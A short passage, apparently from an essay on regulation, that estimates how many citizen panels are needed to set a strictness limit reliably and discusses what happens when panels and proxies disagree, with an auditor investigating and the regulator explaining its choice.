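One human panel wouldn't be enough, because groups vary. If the strictness that panels agree on has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of nine panels would have a standard error of 0.05. That would be just enough to distinguish a limit of 1% from one of about 1.6%. With twelve people on each panel, the organisers would need 108 people, whom they could pay as some courts pay jurors.

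When the panels and the proxies disagree, either could be wrong. A persuasive speaker may have dominated a panel, or the panels may have missed a household with unusual needs that a proxy represented. If the panels settled on 1% and the proxies on 2%, the auditor should investigate the difference, and the regulator should have to explain which limit it adopted and why.
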